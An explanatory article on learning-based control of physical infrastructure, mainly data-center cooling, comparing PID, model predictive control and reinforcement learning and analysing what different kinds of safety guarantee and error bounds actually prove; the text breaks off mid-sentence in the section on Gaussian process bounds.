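# Learning-based control with robust safety guarantees in physical infrastructure

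## How infrastructure is controlled and where learning enters

Learning-based control runs a physical system with models or decision rules that software has fitted to data, instead of rules that engineers wrote by hand. Data centers, power grids, large buildings and process plants have run under automatic control for decades, and some operators now add learned components, mostly to save energy. These systems have limits, such as a temperature above which computers shut down or a voltage that damages equipment. A robust safety guarantee is a proof that the system stays within its limits for every case in a stated set of model errors and outside influences. Whether infrastructure can keep such a guarantee when AI optimizes it depends on what the learned component does and on the rest of the control system. Data-center cooling is a useful example because several teams have run learned controllers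 in working server halls and published their methods.

### One cooling loop

Nearly all the electricity a server draws turns into heat. In an air-cooled hall, the servers stand in rows of racks, with cold and hot aisles alternating between the rows. Each server takes in air from the cold aisle in front of it and blows it out into the hot aisle behind. Air-handling units, which are large fans with a water-filled coil, draw in the hot air, cool it against the coil and return it to the cold aisles. The warmed water flows to a chiller and to evaporative cooling towers, which cool it for reuse.

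The chiller is a refrigeration machine that moves heat from the chilled water into a second circuit, the condenser water, and the towers pass that heat to the outside air by evaporation. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes plants of this type that can also switch off the chiller's compressor in cold weather and cool the water passively. Halls for dense computing often bring liquid much closer to the chips. *LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) describes the Frontier supercomputer, where 25 cooling distribution units with pumps and heat exchangers carry heat from the cabinets to a central water system and then to the towers. The control problem is similar in both kinds of plant.

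Control engineers call the physical system under control the plant, and they divide its variables into actions, state and disturbances. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, a 2018 Google study by Lazic, Lu and colleagues, does this for a large server floor. The actions, which the controller sets, are the fan speed and water-valve opening of each air-handling unit. The state consists of the measurements that the controller predicts or regulates: cold-aisle temperatures, pressure differences between aisles, and the temperatures of the air entering and leaving each unit. The disturbances are influences that the controller cannot choose, such as the power draw of the servers and the temperature of the arriving water.

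Whether a variable counts as a disturbance or a decision depends on where one draws the system boundary. Chilled-water temperature is a disturbance on the server floor, but it is chosen in the chiller plant next door. Server load is a disturbance to the cooling system, but people and scheduling software decide it. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, criticize control studies for treating workload as an external process. This matters for safety because any assumption about the largest possible jump in load is also an assumption about software that someone else controls.

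A setpoint is the value a controller aims for, and a limit is a value the plant should not cross. ASHRAE, the American engineering society for heating and cooling, recommends air of 18 to 27 °C at the server inlet and allows 15 to 32 °C for its equipment class A1. Van Geet and Sickinger (2024), in *Best Practices Guide for Energy-Efficient Data Center Design*, explain that the recommended range is meant for high reliability, while manufacturers have tested the allowable range only for whether equipment functions. They suggest a setpoint of about 25 to 26 °C, which leaves a margin below the recommended maximum. A letter from ASHRAE (2025) to the European Commission cites reports of data centers running above that maximum, including a Facebook data center at 29.4 °C and a Microsoft site in Dublin at 35 °C. The temperature limit that a safety guarantee would have to enforce is therefore partly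 a business decision.

### Controllers, supervisors and trips

Most of the moment-to-moment work falls to PID controllers (proportional–integral–derivative). A PID controller is a formula that turns the error $e$, here the measured temperature minus the setpoint, into a command $u$ for a fan or valve:

$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

The first term responds to the present error. The second grows as long as an error persists, which removes a lasting offset. The third responds to how fast the error changes. An engineer tunes the three gains $K_p$, $K_i$ and $K_d$. The formula contains no forecast or model of the hall.

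*Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026) simulates a controller that uses fans to hold cooling water at 45 °C, with only the proportional and integral terms. When the server load steps to a new level at midnight, the controller briefly overcools the water, then brings it back to within 0.1 °C of the setpoint in under seven minutes.

On the server floor that Lazic and colleagues studied, each air-handling unit had its own PID controller. The servers depend on the cold-aisle temperature, but the controllers regulated the air leaving each unit instead, because the aisle responds slowly and is affected by several units at once. The controllers also worked independently, so some units could end up nearly idle while others ran at full capacity. A supervisory program rebalanced the load using rules of thumb.

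Chiller plants have the same kind of supervisor, called a sequence of operations, a set of rules that determines which machines to switch on and which setpoints to give them. Good rules are hard to write. Whoever writes them has to understand the controls, the specific hardware and the system's design, and also write clearly, according to the ASHRAE handbook chapter *Design and Application of Controls*. The number of possible setpoint combinations is enormous, and the best one changes with weather and load, so in practice the rules stay coarse.

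Trips, alarms and interlocks sit beneath both layers. *Software vs Hardwired Interlocks Part I* (Ryan, 2025) defines an interlock as a dependency in which one process cannot operate unless another is in a certain state. For example, a pressure switch in a supply duct disables the air handler when the switch triggers. Interlocks can run in software or be wired into the circuit, where a faulty control program cannot override them. SMU's *BAS Master Sequence of Operations* (2021), a campus control specification, requires an air handler to shut down and raise an alarm when its freeze sensor triggers. For boilers, ASHRAE's *Design and Application of Controls* requires the operating controls to leave the safety controls working in every mode.

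These devices protect the machine they are installed on, usually by switching it off. That is suitable for a boiler, but a server hall needs continuous cooling. A trip that stops an air handler to keep its coil from freezing also leaves the servers with one fewer air handler, and none of the trips just described keeps a cold aisle below 27 °C.

### Spare cooling and what an optimizer could save

Hand-tuned systems tend to cool too much. Van Geet and Sickinger describe data-center cooling as typically significantly oversized, and NREL (2024), the US renewable-energy laboratory where both work, adds that halls typically circulate more air than the equipment requires. Incentives explain much of this, since overcooling slightly raises the electricity bill, while overheating can cause an outage that someone is blamed for. An engineer who has to pick one set of gains and setpoints for all seasons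 will pick cautious ones. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, report that most data centers still use manually tuned PID controllers that run conservatively to prevent overheating. The excess cooling is a kind of safety margin, but nobody has calculated how much protection it provides.

It also wastes energy, because fan power rises with the cube of fan speed. A fan at 80% of its full speed needs only about half the power ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$). Two fans at moderate speed can therefore move the same air with less power than one at full speed and one idling, but independent PID controllers fail to coordinate the fans this way.

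Other savings require balancing one machine's energy use against another's. Colder condenser water means more work for the tower fans and less for the chiller, and the best balance depends on load, humidity and how many machines are running. In the plants Luo and colleagues studied, the rule-based supervisor held the condenser-water setpoint fixed. Their learned controller varied it, which was one of several changes behind savings of 9% and 13% at two sites. Warmer air in the hall also saves cooling energy, but only up to a point, because the servers' internal fans speed up. Van Geet and Sickinger give the example of a server whose fans run 30% faster when the inlet air warms from 25 to 33 °C, which more than doubles their power.

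The usual estimate of cooling's share of data center energy is uncertain. Zhan and colleagues put it at 30 to 40% for a typical data center, but they take the number for large sites from a 2014 survey of electricity use between 2007 and 2012. In their own two server rooms, the air-side units drew only about 4 to 6% as much power as the servers, not counting chillers, pumps and cooling towers.

### Model predictive control and reinforcement learning

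Model predictive control (MPC) plans ahead with a model, carries out the first step of the plan and then plans again. Lazic and colleagues used a linear model with time steps of 30 seconds:

$$x[t]=\sum_{k=1}^{5}A_k\,x[t-k]+\sum_{k=1}^{5}B_k\,u[t-k]+C\,d[t-1]$$

Here $x$ is the state, $u$ the actions and $d$ the disturbances, and the software estimates the matrices $A_k$, $B_k$ and $C$ from data. The next temperatures and pressures are a weighted sum of the last two and a half minutes of measurements and commands, plus the effect of the latest server load and water temperature. Every 30 seconds, an optimizer searches for the plan of future fan and valve commands, about 1,200 numbers in all, that minimizes the predicted sum of squared deviations from the setpoints and squared fan and valve effort. The controller sends the first command of the plan, reads the sensors and starts over, so new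 measurements keep correcting the model's prediction errors.

Two details of this design matter for safety. First, the optimizer has hard bounds on the fan and valve commands and on how fast they may change, but none on temperature, so a plan that lets the cold aisle get too warm is penalized but not ruled out. Second, the optimizer computes the whole plan using the current server load and water temperature, without accounting for changes in either. It uses the model as a nominal model, a single best estimate with no allowance for error.

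Reinforcement learning (RL) learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, from data on actions and their measured results. In Luo and colleagues' work on chiller plants, the state was a list of 50 measurements taken every five minutes, the action was a list of 12 settings, and the reward was the negative of the energy used. An RL algorithm first fits a value function $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the current policy from then on. It then changes the policy to prefer actions with a higher $Q$, and repeats both steps with data from the changed policy. Some systems train a neural network to output the action directly. Luo and colleagues' controller instead scored up to 100,000 candidate actions at every step, discarded those predicted to breach a limit, and usually took the best of the rest.

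Ordinary RL learns by trial and error, which is risky in a server hall full of customers' machines. Offline RL learns only from recorded data. Zhan and colleagues trained on 15 to 20 months of logs from two server rooms. Their reward subtracts the cube of each fan speed and a penalty for warm aisles. The penalty is close to zero well below the temperature threshold and rises roughly in proportion to the excess above it. As in the MPC example, exceeding the limit is penalized rather than forbidden.

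Luo and colleagues preferred RL to MPC because RL does not require a detailed physics model of each building. This is a good argument against MPC with hand-built models, but a much weaker one against the MPC used by Lazic and colleagues, who estimated their model from three hours of data.

### Three places for a learned component

Learning can supply the model. On the data center floor that Lazic and colleagues studied, conventional optimization then used the model to choose control actions, with explicit bounds that an engineer can read and change. This arrangement is the closest to classical control theory because the learned part makes a prediction that engineers can check against the next measurement.

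Learning can also supply the policy itself. Zhan and colleagues' policy sets the fan speeds and valve openings of air-handling units directly every five minutes, replacing the units' PID control. To smooth the commands, the system averages each output with the previous four, so a sudden change in the policy's output takes full effect only after 20 minutes. This delay, which a savings figure does not measure, is long compared with the seven-minute recovery in the simulated PID loop.

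The more cautious choice is to let the learned component pick setpoints and leave the existing controllers to reach them. Luo and colleagues did this with a building management system that checked each recommendation and could change it before passing it on. Naug and colleagues built a simulation of Frontier's cooling in which RL adjusts the towers' water-temperature setpoints. Other kinds of optimizers can also choose setpoints. *Co-Design Optimization for Data Center Cooling System via Digital Twin* (2026) computes Frontier's water flow and supply temperature from a simplified physical model, and lets the water run warmer to save fan energy as long as a thermal constraint holds.

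When a learned controller chooses the setpoints, the PID loops still absorb fast fluctuations. They don't protect against a bad setpoint, since a PID controller will hold chilled water at 11 °C as accurately as at 5 °C. Limiting each setpoint to a fixed range, such as the 4.4 to 11.1 °C that Luo and colleagues allowed for their chillers, does help, provided that every combination of setpoints within the ranges is safe in all weather and at all loads.

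A single system can combine these arrangements. The system of Luo and colleagues, for example, learned a value function, derived a policy from it and sent out setpoints. A safety argument requires knowing both what the software learned and what still lies between its output and the machines.

### Accurate on average

Training minimizes average error, and rare events have little effect on an average. A plant that records a measurement every five minutes collects about 105,000 a year. If a dangerous condition lasts one hour in that year, it accounts for only 12 of them. A model could be badly wrong on all 12 and still score very well on the usual accuracy measures.

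More data of the same kind does not fix this. Lazic and colleagues also trained their model on a week of PID logs, 56 times as much data as the three hours of deliberate random exploration. The resulting controller strayed further from its setpoints and cost more to run under comparable conditions, because the PID controllers had kept the hall so steady that the logs held little information about the effects of fans and valves. Luo and colleagues had a more severe version of the problem. Their rule-based supervisor had repeated many of the same actions throughout the logs, and a network trained on them often gave the same prediction whatever action they fed in. The network's error on the logs was still low, so they found the fault only by testing whether its predictions moved in the direction that engineers expected.

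Optimization makes such errors worse because it searches for the action with the best predicted result, and an action can look best simply because the prediction is wrong. Zhan and colleagues explain that value estimates outside the recorded data can be too high, with the error growing over repeated updates. They keep the policy close to the recorded actions and consistent with a physical symmetry, which makes large errors less likely but does not bound them.

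Plants also change after the model is trained. In one case that Luo and colleagues report, the sensors inside the chillers read about 1 °C higher than the sensor on the shared supply pipe, where the limit was 7.2 °C. The learned controller compensated by setting the chillers to 8.3 °C, which was efficient and kept the supply water within the limit. If a technician had then recalibrated the chiller sensors, the same setpoint would have produced water above the limit until the model adapted.

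Simulators can supply the rare conditions that logs lack. Meta (2022) built one because a miscalculation on a live site could cause a loss of power. It has used simulator-trained RL to set supply airflow since 2021, according to *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (Meta, 2024). *Closed Loop Cooling Explained* (Meta, 2026) reports that the company later extended the approach to its air-cooled data centers. But simulators can omit conditions too. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* compared two simulations, and only one showed the seven-minute transient after a load step. The other assumes that the water reaches its setpoint within each time step, so a policy trained in it would get no experience of the transient. This transient is harmless because it errs on the cold side. Field tests might expose more harmful omissions, but they are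 scarce. Of the 28 control studies that Ullah and colleagues classified, mostly from their abstracts, 18 had been tested only in simulation and 5 on physical hardware or in a working facility.

Even a successful field test covers only a small range of operating conditions. In the trials by Lazic and colleagues, the arriving water stayed at roughly 20 to 21 °C and the servers ran at about 65 to 85% of their maximum load. A chiller failure on a hot afternoon would push the water temperature well outside that range. Lazic and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that rare conditions may call for further exploration, but they do not discuss it further. Exploring under such conditions would mean trying random fan and valve settings when the hall has the least cooling to spare, with the same temperature limit in force.

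## What counts as a safety guarantee

Researchers call a learned controller "safe" on at least five grounds. The strongest is a proof that the plant stays within its limits in every case in a stated set. Others are a high probability of staying within the limits for a whole run, a cap on the expected number of violations, and a penalty for violations in the reward. Sometimes the only ground is that the controller has run for a while without a violation. A controller can meet some of these criteria and still violate its limits repeatedly, for example by overheating a server hall every year.

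*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) sorts safety requirements into three levels. At Level III the safety limits are guaranteed to hold, at Level II they hold with a stated probability, and at Level I the design only encourages the controller to respect them. A record without violations does not qualify for any level, because it shows only that none have happened so far, not that the design rules them out.

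In the definitions below, the plant has state $x_t$ at step $t$, the controller takes action $u_t$, and a disturbance $d_t$ acts on the plant, which then moves to $x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u_t,d_t)$. A limit is a function $c$ that must not become positive. For a cold aisle with a maximum of 27 °C, $c(x_t)$ is the aisle temperature minus 27.

### Every case in a stated set

A robust guarantee is a proof that

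$$c(x_t)\le 0\quad\text{for all } t=1,\dots,T \text{ and all } (f,d)\in\mathcal{U}$$

The uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ contains every combination of plant behavior $f$ and disturbance sequence $d$ that the designers allow for. Suppose it covers arriving water between 18 and 24 °C, server load that rises by at most 10% in five minutes, and fans that cool up to 15% less than the model predicts. One controller must keep the aisle below 27 °C in all these combinations, including the warmest water together with the fastest rise in load and the weakest fans. This is a Level III guarantee. It requires no estimate of how likely each combination is, but meeting it takes extra energy because the controller always keeps cooling in reserve for a case that may never occur. The guarantee does not apply to conditions outside $\mathcal{U}$, such as water arriving at 25 °C.

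A hard limit inside an optimizer is not a robust guarantee. If Lazic and colleagues had added a hard temperature limit to their model predictive controller, the optimizer would have enforced it only on the temperature predicted by the nominal model. The guarantee would cover an uncertainty set with one member, the nominal model itself. The temperature in the real aisle differs from the prediction by the model's error, so it could still exceed the limit.

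Brunke and colleagues note that designers often mix levels, with hard limits on actions and soft limits on the state, as Lazic and colleagues did. Limits on actions are easy to enforce because the controller chooses the actions. In *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2024) say the main difficulty in training safe RL for power grids is finding actions that also keep the next state within its limits.

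Stability is a separate property that control engineers often prove and readers may mistake for safety. An operating point $x^*$ is stable in the sense of Lyapunov if, for every distance $R$, there is a distance $r$ such that a plant that starts within $r$ of $x^*$ stays within $R$ of it forever. If the plant also returns to $x^*$, the point is asymptotically stable. Neither definition includes a safety limit. An aisle may therefore be stable even if it jumps to 35 °C after a load step, overheating the servers, before it settles back at 25 °C. An aisle that swings between 20 and 26 °C forever stays within the limit without settling.

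The word "robust" is also ambiguous. Brunke and colleagues explain that classical robust control guarantees stability for every disturbance within a bound, and that robust MPC adds a guarantee that states and actions stay within their limits.

### High probability over a whole run

Some disturbances have no natural bound. Engineers often model sensor noise and small fluctuations as Gaussian, and a Gaussian variable exceeds any fixed value sooner or later. A Level III guarantee against it is generally out of reach, so designers use a chance constraint:

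$$\Pr\big(c(x_t)\le 0 \text{ for all } t=1,\dots,T\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

A run fails if the plant breaks the limit even once. Checking this constraint requires a probability distribution for the disturbances, which a robust guarantee does not need. The constraint also does not account for the severity of a failure, so five minutes at 27.1 °C and an afternoon at 45 °C each count as one failed run.

The position of "for all $t$" matters a great deal. Brunke and colleagues define Level II step by step, so that at each $t$ the limit holds with probability at least $p$. Over a long run this is a much weaker requirement than the same probability for the whole run. A controller that decides every five minutes makes 105,120 decisions a year. If each one has an independent chance of one in a million of leading to a violation, the chance of at least one violation in a year is

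$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{105{,}120}\approx 0.10$$

or about 10%. With a decision every 30 seconds, as in the system of Lazic and colleagues, the same one in a million gives about 65% a year. A per-step probability of 99% sounds respectable, but it allows an average of 1,051 violating steps a year at five-minute intervals, or about 88 hours.

In practice, violations cluster in heat waves and equipment faults, so they are not independent. The union bound holds even for dependent events. It states that the probability of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their probabilities. Lu, Zinkevich and colleagues (2017) apply it in *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization*, a Google study motivated by data-center cooling. If each of $T$ steps is safe with probability at least $1-\delta/T$, the whole run is safe with probability at least $1-\delta$.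 Using this bound to limit the chance of a violation to 1% per year means limiting it to about one in ten million for each five-minute step. Lu and colleagues note that the bound can be quite conservative, because a state that is safe now makes the next one more likely to be safe too.

They also point out that the risk of failure grows each time the same run is repeated. A 1% chance of failure per day becomes a 97% chance of at least one failure in a year if the days are independent. Any probability of safety is therefore incomplete without the period it covers.

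The same study separates high probability from what Lu and colleagues call safety in expectation, which requires only that the expected state stays within its limits at every step:

$$\mathbb{E}[x_t]\le s\quad\text{for all } t$$

where $s$ is the vector of limits. Suppose the expected aisle temperature is 26.9 °C and the actual temperature varies around it with a standard deviation of 1 °C. The aisle is safe in expectation, and at any given step it has a 46% chance of being above 27 °C. Lu and colleagues accept that the weaker test may be enough if the plant is almost deterministic. In a hall with steady load and good sensors that may be true most of the time, but the times when it isn't are the ones a guarantee is for.

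### A limit on expected violations

Most research on safe reinforcement learning uses another kind of expectation. A Markov decision process is a model in which the next state depends, up to chance, only on the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost for unsafe behavior and limits the expected total. If every violating step costs 1, the requirement is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbf{1}\{c(x_t)>0\}\Big]\le \xi$$

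Here $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the condition in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and $\xi$ is the allowance. The discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, makes later violations count less. Brunke and colleagues place this at Level I.

With no discounting, an allowance of 12 steps (one hour) a year lets a hall overheat for one hour every year or for ten hours once a decade. The expected totals are equal, but the yearly chance of a violation is 100% in the first case and about 10% in the second, and ten hours of heat may do far more damage than one. Averaging over the steps does not solve this problem. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces a whole-run chance constraint with a requirement that the average probability of being safe, taken over all steps, exceeds $1-\delta$. Every policy that meets the chance constraint meets this requirement,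 but some policies that meet the requirement violate the chance constraint. For example, a hall that overheats for eight hours every year is still safe in more than 99.9% of its steps.

A small allowance does give real protection, however. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven kinds of constraint and show how this one relates to the chance constraint. By the union bound again,

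$$\Pr(\text{at least one violation})\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Pr\big(c(x_t)>0\big)=\mathbb{E}[\text{number of violating steps}]$$

An undiscounted allowance of 0.01 violating steps a year therefore implies at most a 1% chance of any violation in that year, which is a Level II guarantee, but an allowance of 12 implies nothing about that chance. A claim that a policy "satisfies its safety constraint" is uninformative without the value of the allowance, $\xi$.

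Discounting weakens the link, and RL algorithms usually discount. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, work out by how much. They set the allowance so that without discounting the chance of a violation in a run of $n$ steps would be at most $\delta$. With discounting, the proven bound grows to $\delta\kappa$, where

$$\kappa=\frac{1-\gamma^{n}}{n\,(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{\,n-1}}$$

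For a plant with five-minute steps, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=1\%$, this bound is about 6% over one day and 56% over two. Over three days it exceeds 100% and provides no guarantee. This is a smaller problem for the robots that Mestres and colleagues trained, which had ten-second episodes, than for a building that runs all year.

A limit that holds only in expectation is sometimes the right requirement. Su and colleagues mention voltage and line limits that a grid may exceed briefly, although most grid constraints must hold at every instant. In a server hall, the recommended maximum of 27 °C protects long-term reliability, so a cap on total hours above it is reasonable. A temperature at which servers shut down needs a chance constraint or a robust guarantee.

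An algorithm can be given a safety constraint and still have no guarantee of meeting it. Wachi and colleagues list no theoretical safety guarantee for most of the algorithms, including widely used ones, that learn by trial and error under a limit that applies in expectation. Several of the others have a guarantee only after training converges, so the policy may break the limit during training.

### A penalty in the reward

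The simplest method leaves out the constraint and subtracts something from the reward when the plant is outside its limits:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t}\big(r_t-\lambda\max\{0,c(x_t)\}\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ the ordinary reward, such as energy saved, and $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty. Zhan and colleagues trained on data-center logs with a reward of roughly this form. Brunke and colleagues put both penalties and expected limits at Level I, but a penalty is weaker because it sets no threshold that the policy must meet. How often the plant breaks its limits then depends on how much ordinary reward the violations gain relative to the penalty.

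If running the aisle one degree too warm saves energy worth 3 units per step and the penalty is 2, the best policy is to run too warm all the time, and an algorithm that finds it has worked correctly. A larger penalty helps if someone knows how large to make it. Lagrangian methods automate the search by increasing the penalty weight $\lambda$ during training while the policy exceeds a limit in expectation, and lowering it otherwise. Su and colleagues class both plain penalties and Lagrangian methods as encouraging safety without guaranteeing it. Their example is a voltage controller trained this way, where the penalized quantity is how far the voltage at each point in the network strays beyond a 5% deviation from nominal.

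Mestres and colleagues compared a penalty with their constrained method on a humanoid robot that had to squat without lowering its base below 0.4 m. With a well-chosen penalty, PPO, a standard RL algorithm, was about as safe as their method and performed about as well. But the right penalty weight depended heavily on the task, and they found no clear way to select it in advance. In a separate task, flying a small drone around obstacles, larger penalties made PPO's training unstable. A penalty can therefore produce a safe policy, but the only way to know whether it has is to check the policy by some other means.

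A penalty also affects what the controller learns only if the training data contain violations or near-violations. If a year of logs contains no chiller failure, the penalty for overheating during one adds nothing to the training objective, whatever the value of $\lambda$.

### A record without violations

A trial on the real plant covers everything that the model leaves out, which no proof can do. But a clean record supports a much weaker conclusion than it seems to. Take a controller that has run for 2,000 hours without a violation, about the length of the trials that Zhan and colleagues report. If violations occur independently at a constant rate $\rho$ per hour, the chance of seeing none in 2,000 hours is $e^{-2000\rho}$. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of $\rho$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

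$$e^{-2000\rho}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad\rho=\frac{\ln 20}{2000}\approx\frac{3}{2000}=0.0015\ \text{per hour}$$

A year has 8,760 hours, so the record is compatible with about 13 violations a year. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the record cannot show that.

Functional-safety standards, which set reliability requirements for protective equipment, use much smaller numbers. Britain's Health and Safety Executive does not accept claims below $10^{-5}$ dangerous failures per hour for a control system that was not designed as a safety system. For high-integrity protective systems, the lowest claim is $10^{-9}$. Brown (2000), in *Determination of Safety Requirements for Safety-Related Protection and Control Systems*, explains that the $10^{-5}$ limit in the international standard IEC 61508 is meant to stop designers from making unrealistic claims for their control system to justify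 a less reliable safety system behind it.

The bound from 2,000 hours without a failure is 150 times higher than the modest figure of $10^{-5}$ per hour. Supporting $10^{-5}$ at the same confidence takes 300,000 hours without a failure, or 34 years. Supporting $10^{-9}$ takes about 340,000 years. The standard concerns harm to people, so a warm aisle is usually not a dangerous failure in its sense. The comparison therefore illustrates what a test of a given length can show, not what the law requires of a server hall.

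Brown's example of a safety function that must work continuously is a control loop that keeps a temperature below an upper limit. Such functions are rare in process plants, where a trip usually activates when the temperature gets too high. A server hall has fewer options because the ordinary trips on its air handlers switch cooling off. If nothing else keeps the aisle below its limit, the cooling controller is performing a continuous safety function in Brown's sense.

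Engineers can pool the hours of many halls, so that a hundred halls reach 300,000 hours in about four months. This works only if all of them run the same controller under the conditions in which it will later operate. The rate also has to be constant, and in cooling it isn't. Two thousand hours is 83 days, which can pass without a heat wave. The problem is old for software on which lives depend. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical testing would take impossible amounts of time. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 also recognizes how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability this way.

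### If the assumptions hold

Robust guarantees and chance constraints can establish levels of safety that no test can, because they rest on a proof. The proof shows that if the assumptions hold, the limits hold, either always or with the stated probability. If an assumption is false for the plant, the theorem is still true but doesn't apply to it. Brunke and colleagues write that safety guarantees can only come from the assumptions and structure in the problem formulation.

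The usual assumptions are these:

- **The disturbances stay within their bounds or follow their stated distribution.** A chiller failure can break the bound on water temperature, and a scheduler that starts a large computing job can break the bound on load.
- **The true plant belongs to the class of models considered.** Lu and colleagues assume that the next state is a linear function of the present state and action, plus Gaussian noise. Fan power and valve flow are not linear, so this can hold only near the usual operating point.
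- **Sensors and actuators work.** A proof about the measured temperature covers the real one only if the sensor is right. A stuck valve likewise breaks any proof in which the valve obeys commands.
- **The written limits are the ones that matter.** Lu and colleagues mention that an operator could apply a temperature limit to every sensor, or to the average or the median. A controller can keep the average below 27 °C with certainty while one rack sits in air at 33 °C.

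Most proofs also assume that the plant starts in a safe state or that some known action will bring it to one. For data-center cooling, Lu and colleagues assume that high fan speeds and water flow will do this for routine unsafe states, meaning those not caused by a significant system failure. The assumption is sensible, but it excludes the event that worries operators most. Su and colleagues similarly warn that a power-grid controller that satisfies its constraints in theory may break them on the real system because of differences between simulator and grid, uncertain load and renewable output, and flaws in the algorithm.

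One guarantee can combine the two kinds of uncertainty. Lu and colleagues estimate their model from data and draw a region around the estimate that contains the true model with probability $1-\alpha$. They look for actions that are safe under the worst model in the region. The guarantee is robust inside the region but only probabilistic overall, because the region may not contain the true model.

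The same arithmetic applies to assumptions in general. If $A$ is the event that all assumptions hold for a year, and the proof limits the chance of a violation to $\delta$ when they do, then

$$\Pr(\text{violation})\le \delta+\Pr(\text{not }A)$$

Suppose the proof gives a $\delta$ of one in a million, and a chiller failure outside the uncertainty set has a 5% chance of happening in any year. Even if every other assumption is certain to hold, the operator can rely only on a bound of about 5%. Widening the uncertainty set or adding a spare chiller would lower that bound, while a proof with a smaller $\delta$ would hardly change it.

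## Bounding the error of a learned model

Part of an uncertainty set comes from engineering knowledge, such as the warmest water a chiller plant delivers in normal operation. The rest describes how far the learned model may be from the real plant, which engineers have to work out from data. Data alone cannot bound this error, because infinitely many curves pass through the same measurements and differ elsewhere. Every method therefore adds an assumption about the plant, and its error bound is justified only if that assumption is true.

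The same example can illustrate all the methods. At constant server load, engineers measure the temperature of a cold aisle at three fan speeds and read 25.0 °C at 60%, 24.0 °C at 70% and 23.2 °C at 80%. Each reading is within 0.2 °C of the true temperature, and the aisle's limit is 27 °C. The engineers want to predict the temperature at 65%, between two of the measurements, and at 40%, far from all of them. An optimizer would tend to select 40% because the fans would draw only about 30% of the power they need at 60%.

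### Ruling out models with bounded noise

Set-membership estimation keeps every model that could have produced the data. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning the Uncertainty Sets of Linear Control Systems via Set Membership*, analyze it for a linear plant

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t$$

in which the disturbance $w_t$ always lies in a known bounded set $\mathcal{W}$. Let $\theta=(A,B)$ be the unknown matrices and $z_t$ the state and action stacked into one vector. After $T$ steps the uncertainty set is

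$$\Theta_T=\bigcap_{t=0}^{T-1}\{\theta : x_{t+1}-\theta z_t\in\mathcal{W}\}$$

The method starts with all possible matrices. Each new measurement eliminates those that are consistent with it only if the disturbance was outside $\mathcal{W}$. The true model is never eliminated, provided that every disturbance was in $\mathcal{W}$. This argument involves no probability, so it can directly support a robust guarantee.

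In the example, a straight line remains possible if it passes within 0.2 °C of all three readings. The possible lines stay close together between the measurements and spread apart beyond them.

The set also has to become small enough to be useful. Li and colleagues prove that, for several common noise distributions, its size shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/T$. The usual error bound for least-squares estimates, on which most learning theory bases its confidence regions, shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. But the bound from Li and colleagues grows steeply with the size of the plant. Doubling both the number of state variables and the number of actions multiplies it by $2^{3.5}$, or about 11. The data must also vary in every direction, so steady logs, like those Lazic and colleagues recorded from PID controllers, would leave the set large.

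If $\mathcal{W}$ is too large, the set of models stays valid but never shrinks to the true model. If $\mathcal{W}$ is too small, a single large disturbance can rule out the true plant, and the controller then protects against the wrong set of models. Li and colleagues offer a variant that learns a cautious noise bound from data but converges more slowly.

The method also assumes that the true plant has the same form as the model. *Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems* (2026) extends the analysis to nonlinear plants with unknown parameters, but someone still has to choose the nonlinear terms. In the example, the three readings do not show that the aisle follows a straight line down to 40%.

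### Gaussian processes and the factor β

A Gaussian process does not need a fixed form. It needs a kernel $k(x,x')$, a function that expresses how closely the values at two inputs are related. The usual kernels fall from 1 towards 0 as the inputs move apart, over a distance called the length scale. Given measurements $y$ at inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the prediction and its standard deviation are

$$\mu(x)=k_x^\top(K+\lambda I)^{-1}y,\qquad \sigma^2(x)=k(x,x)-k_x^\top(K+\lambda I)^{-1}k_x$$

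where $K$ contains the kernel values between all pairs of measured inputs, $k_x$ those between $x$ and the measured inputs, and $\lambda$ is the assumed noise variance. Near the data $\sigma$ is small. Far away it returns to its starting value, and $\mu$ returns to a default guess.

The measured values $y$ do not appear in the formula for $\sigma$. With a fixed kernel, three readings that fit a smooth curve and three that jump about wildly give the same standard deviation. So $\sigma$ becomes an error bound only with a further assumption about the function. The bound has the form

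$$|f(x)-\mu(x)|\le\beta\,\sigma(x)\quad\text{for all } x$$

and holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$\beta=B+\frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{\ln\det\!\big(I+K/\lambda\big)+2\ln(1/\delta)}$$

In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) build this version from earlier theory so that a computer can evaluate it directly. $R$ measures the size of the noise, and the square root grows with more data. $B$ is an upper bound on the true function's norm in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS).

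An RKHS contains the functions that one can build by adding up copies of the kernel, each centered at some input $c_i$ and scaled by a coefficient $a_i$. The norm of such a function is

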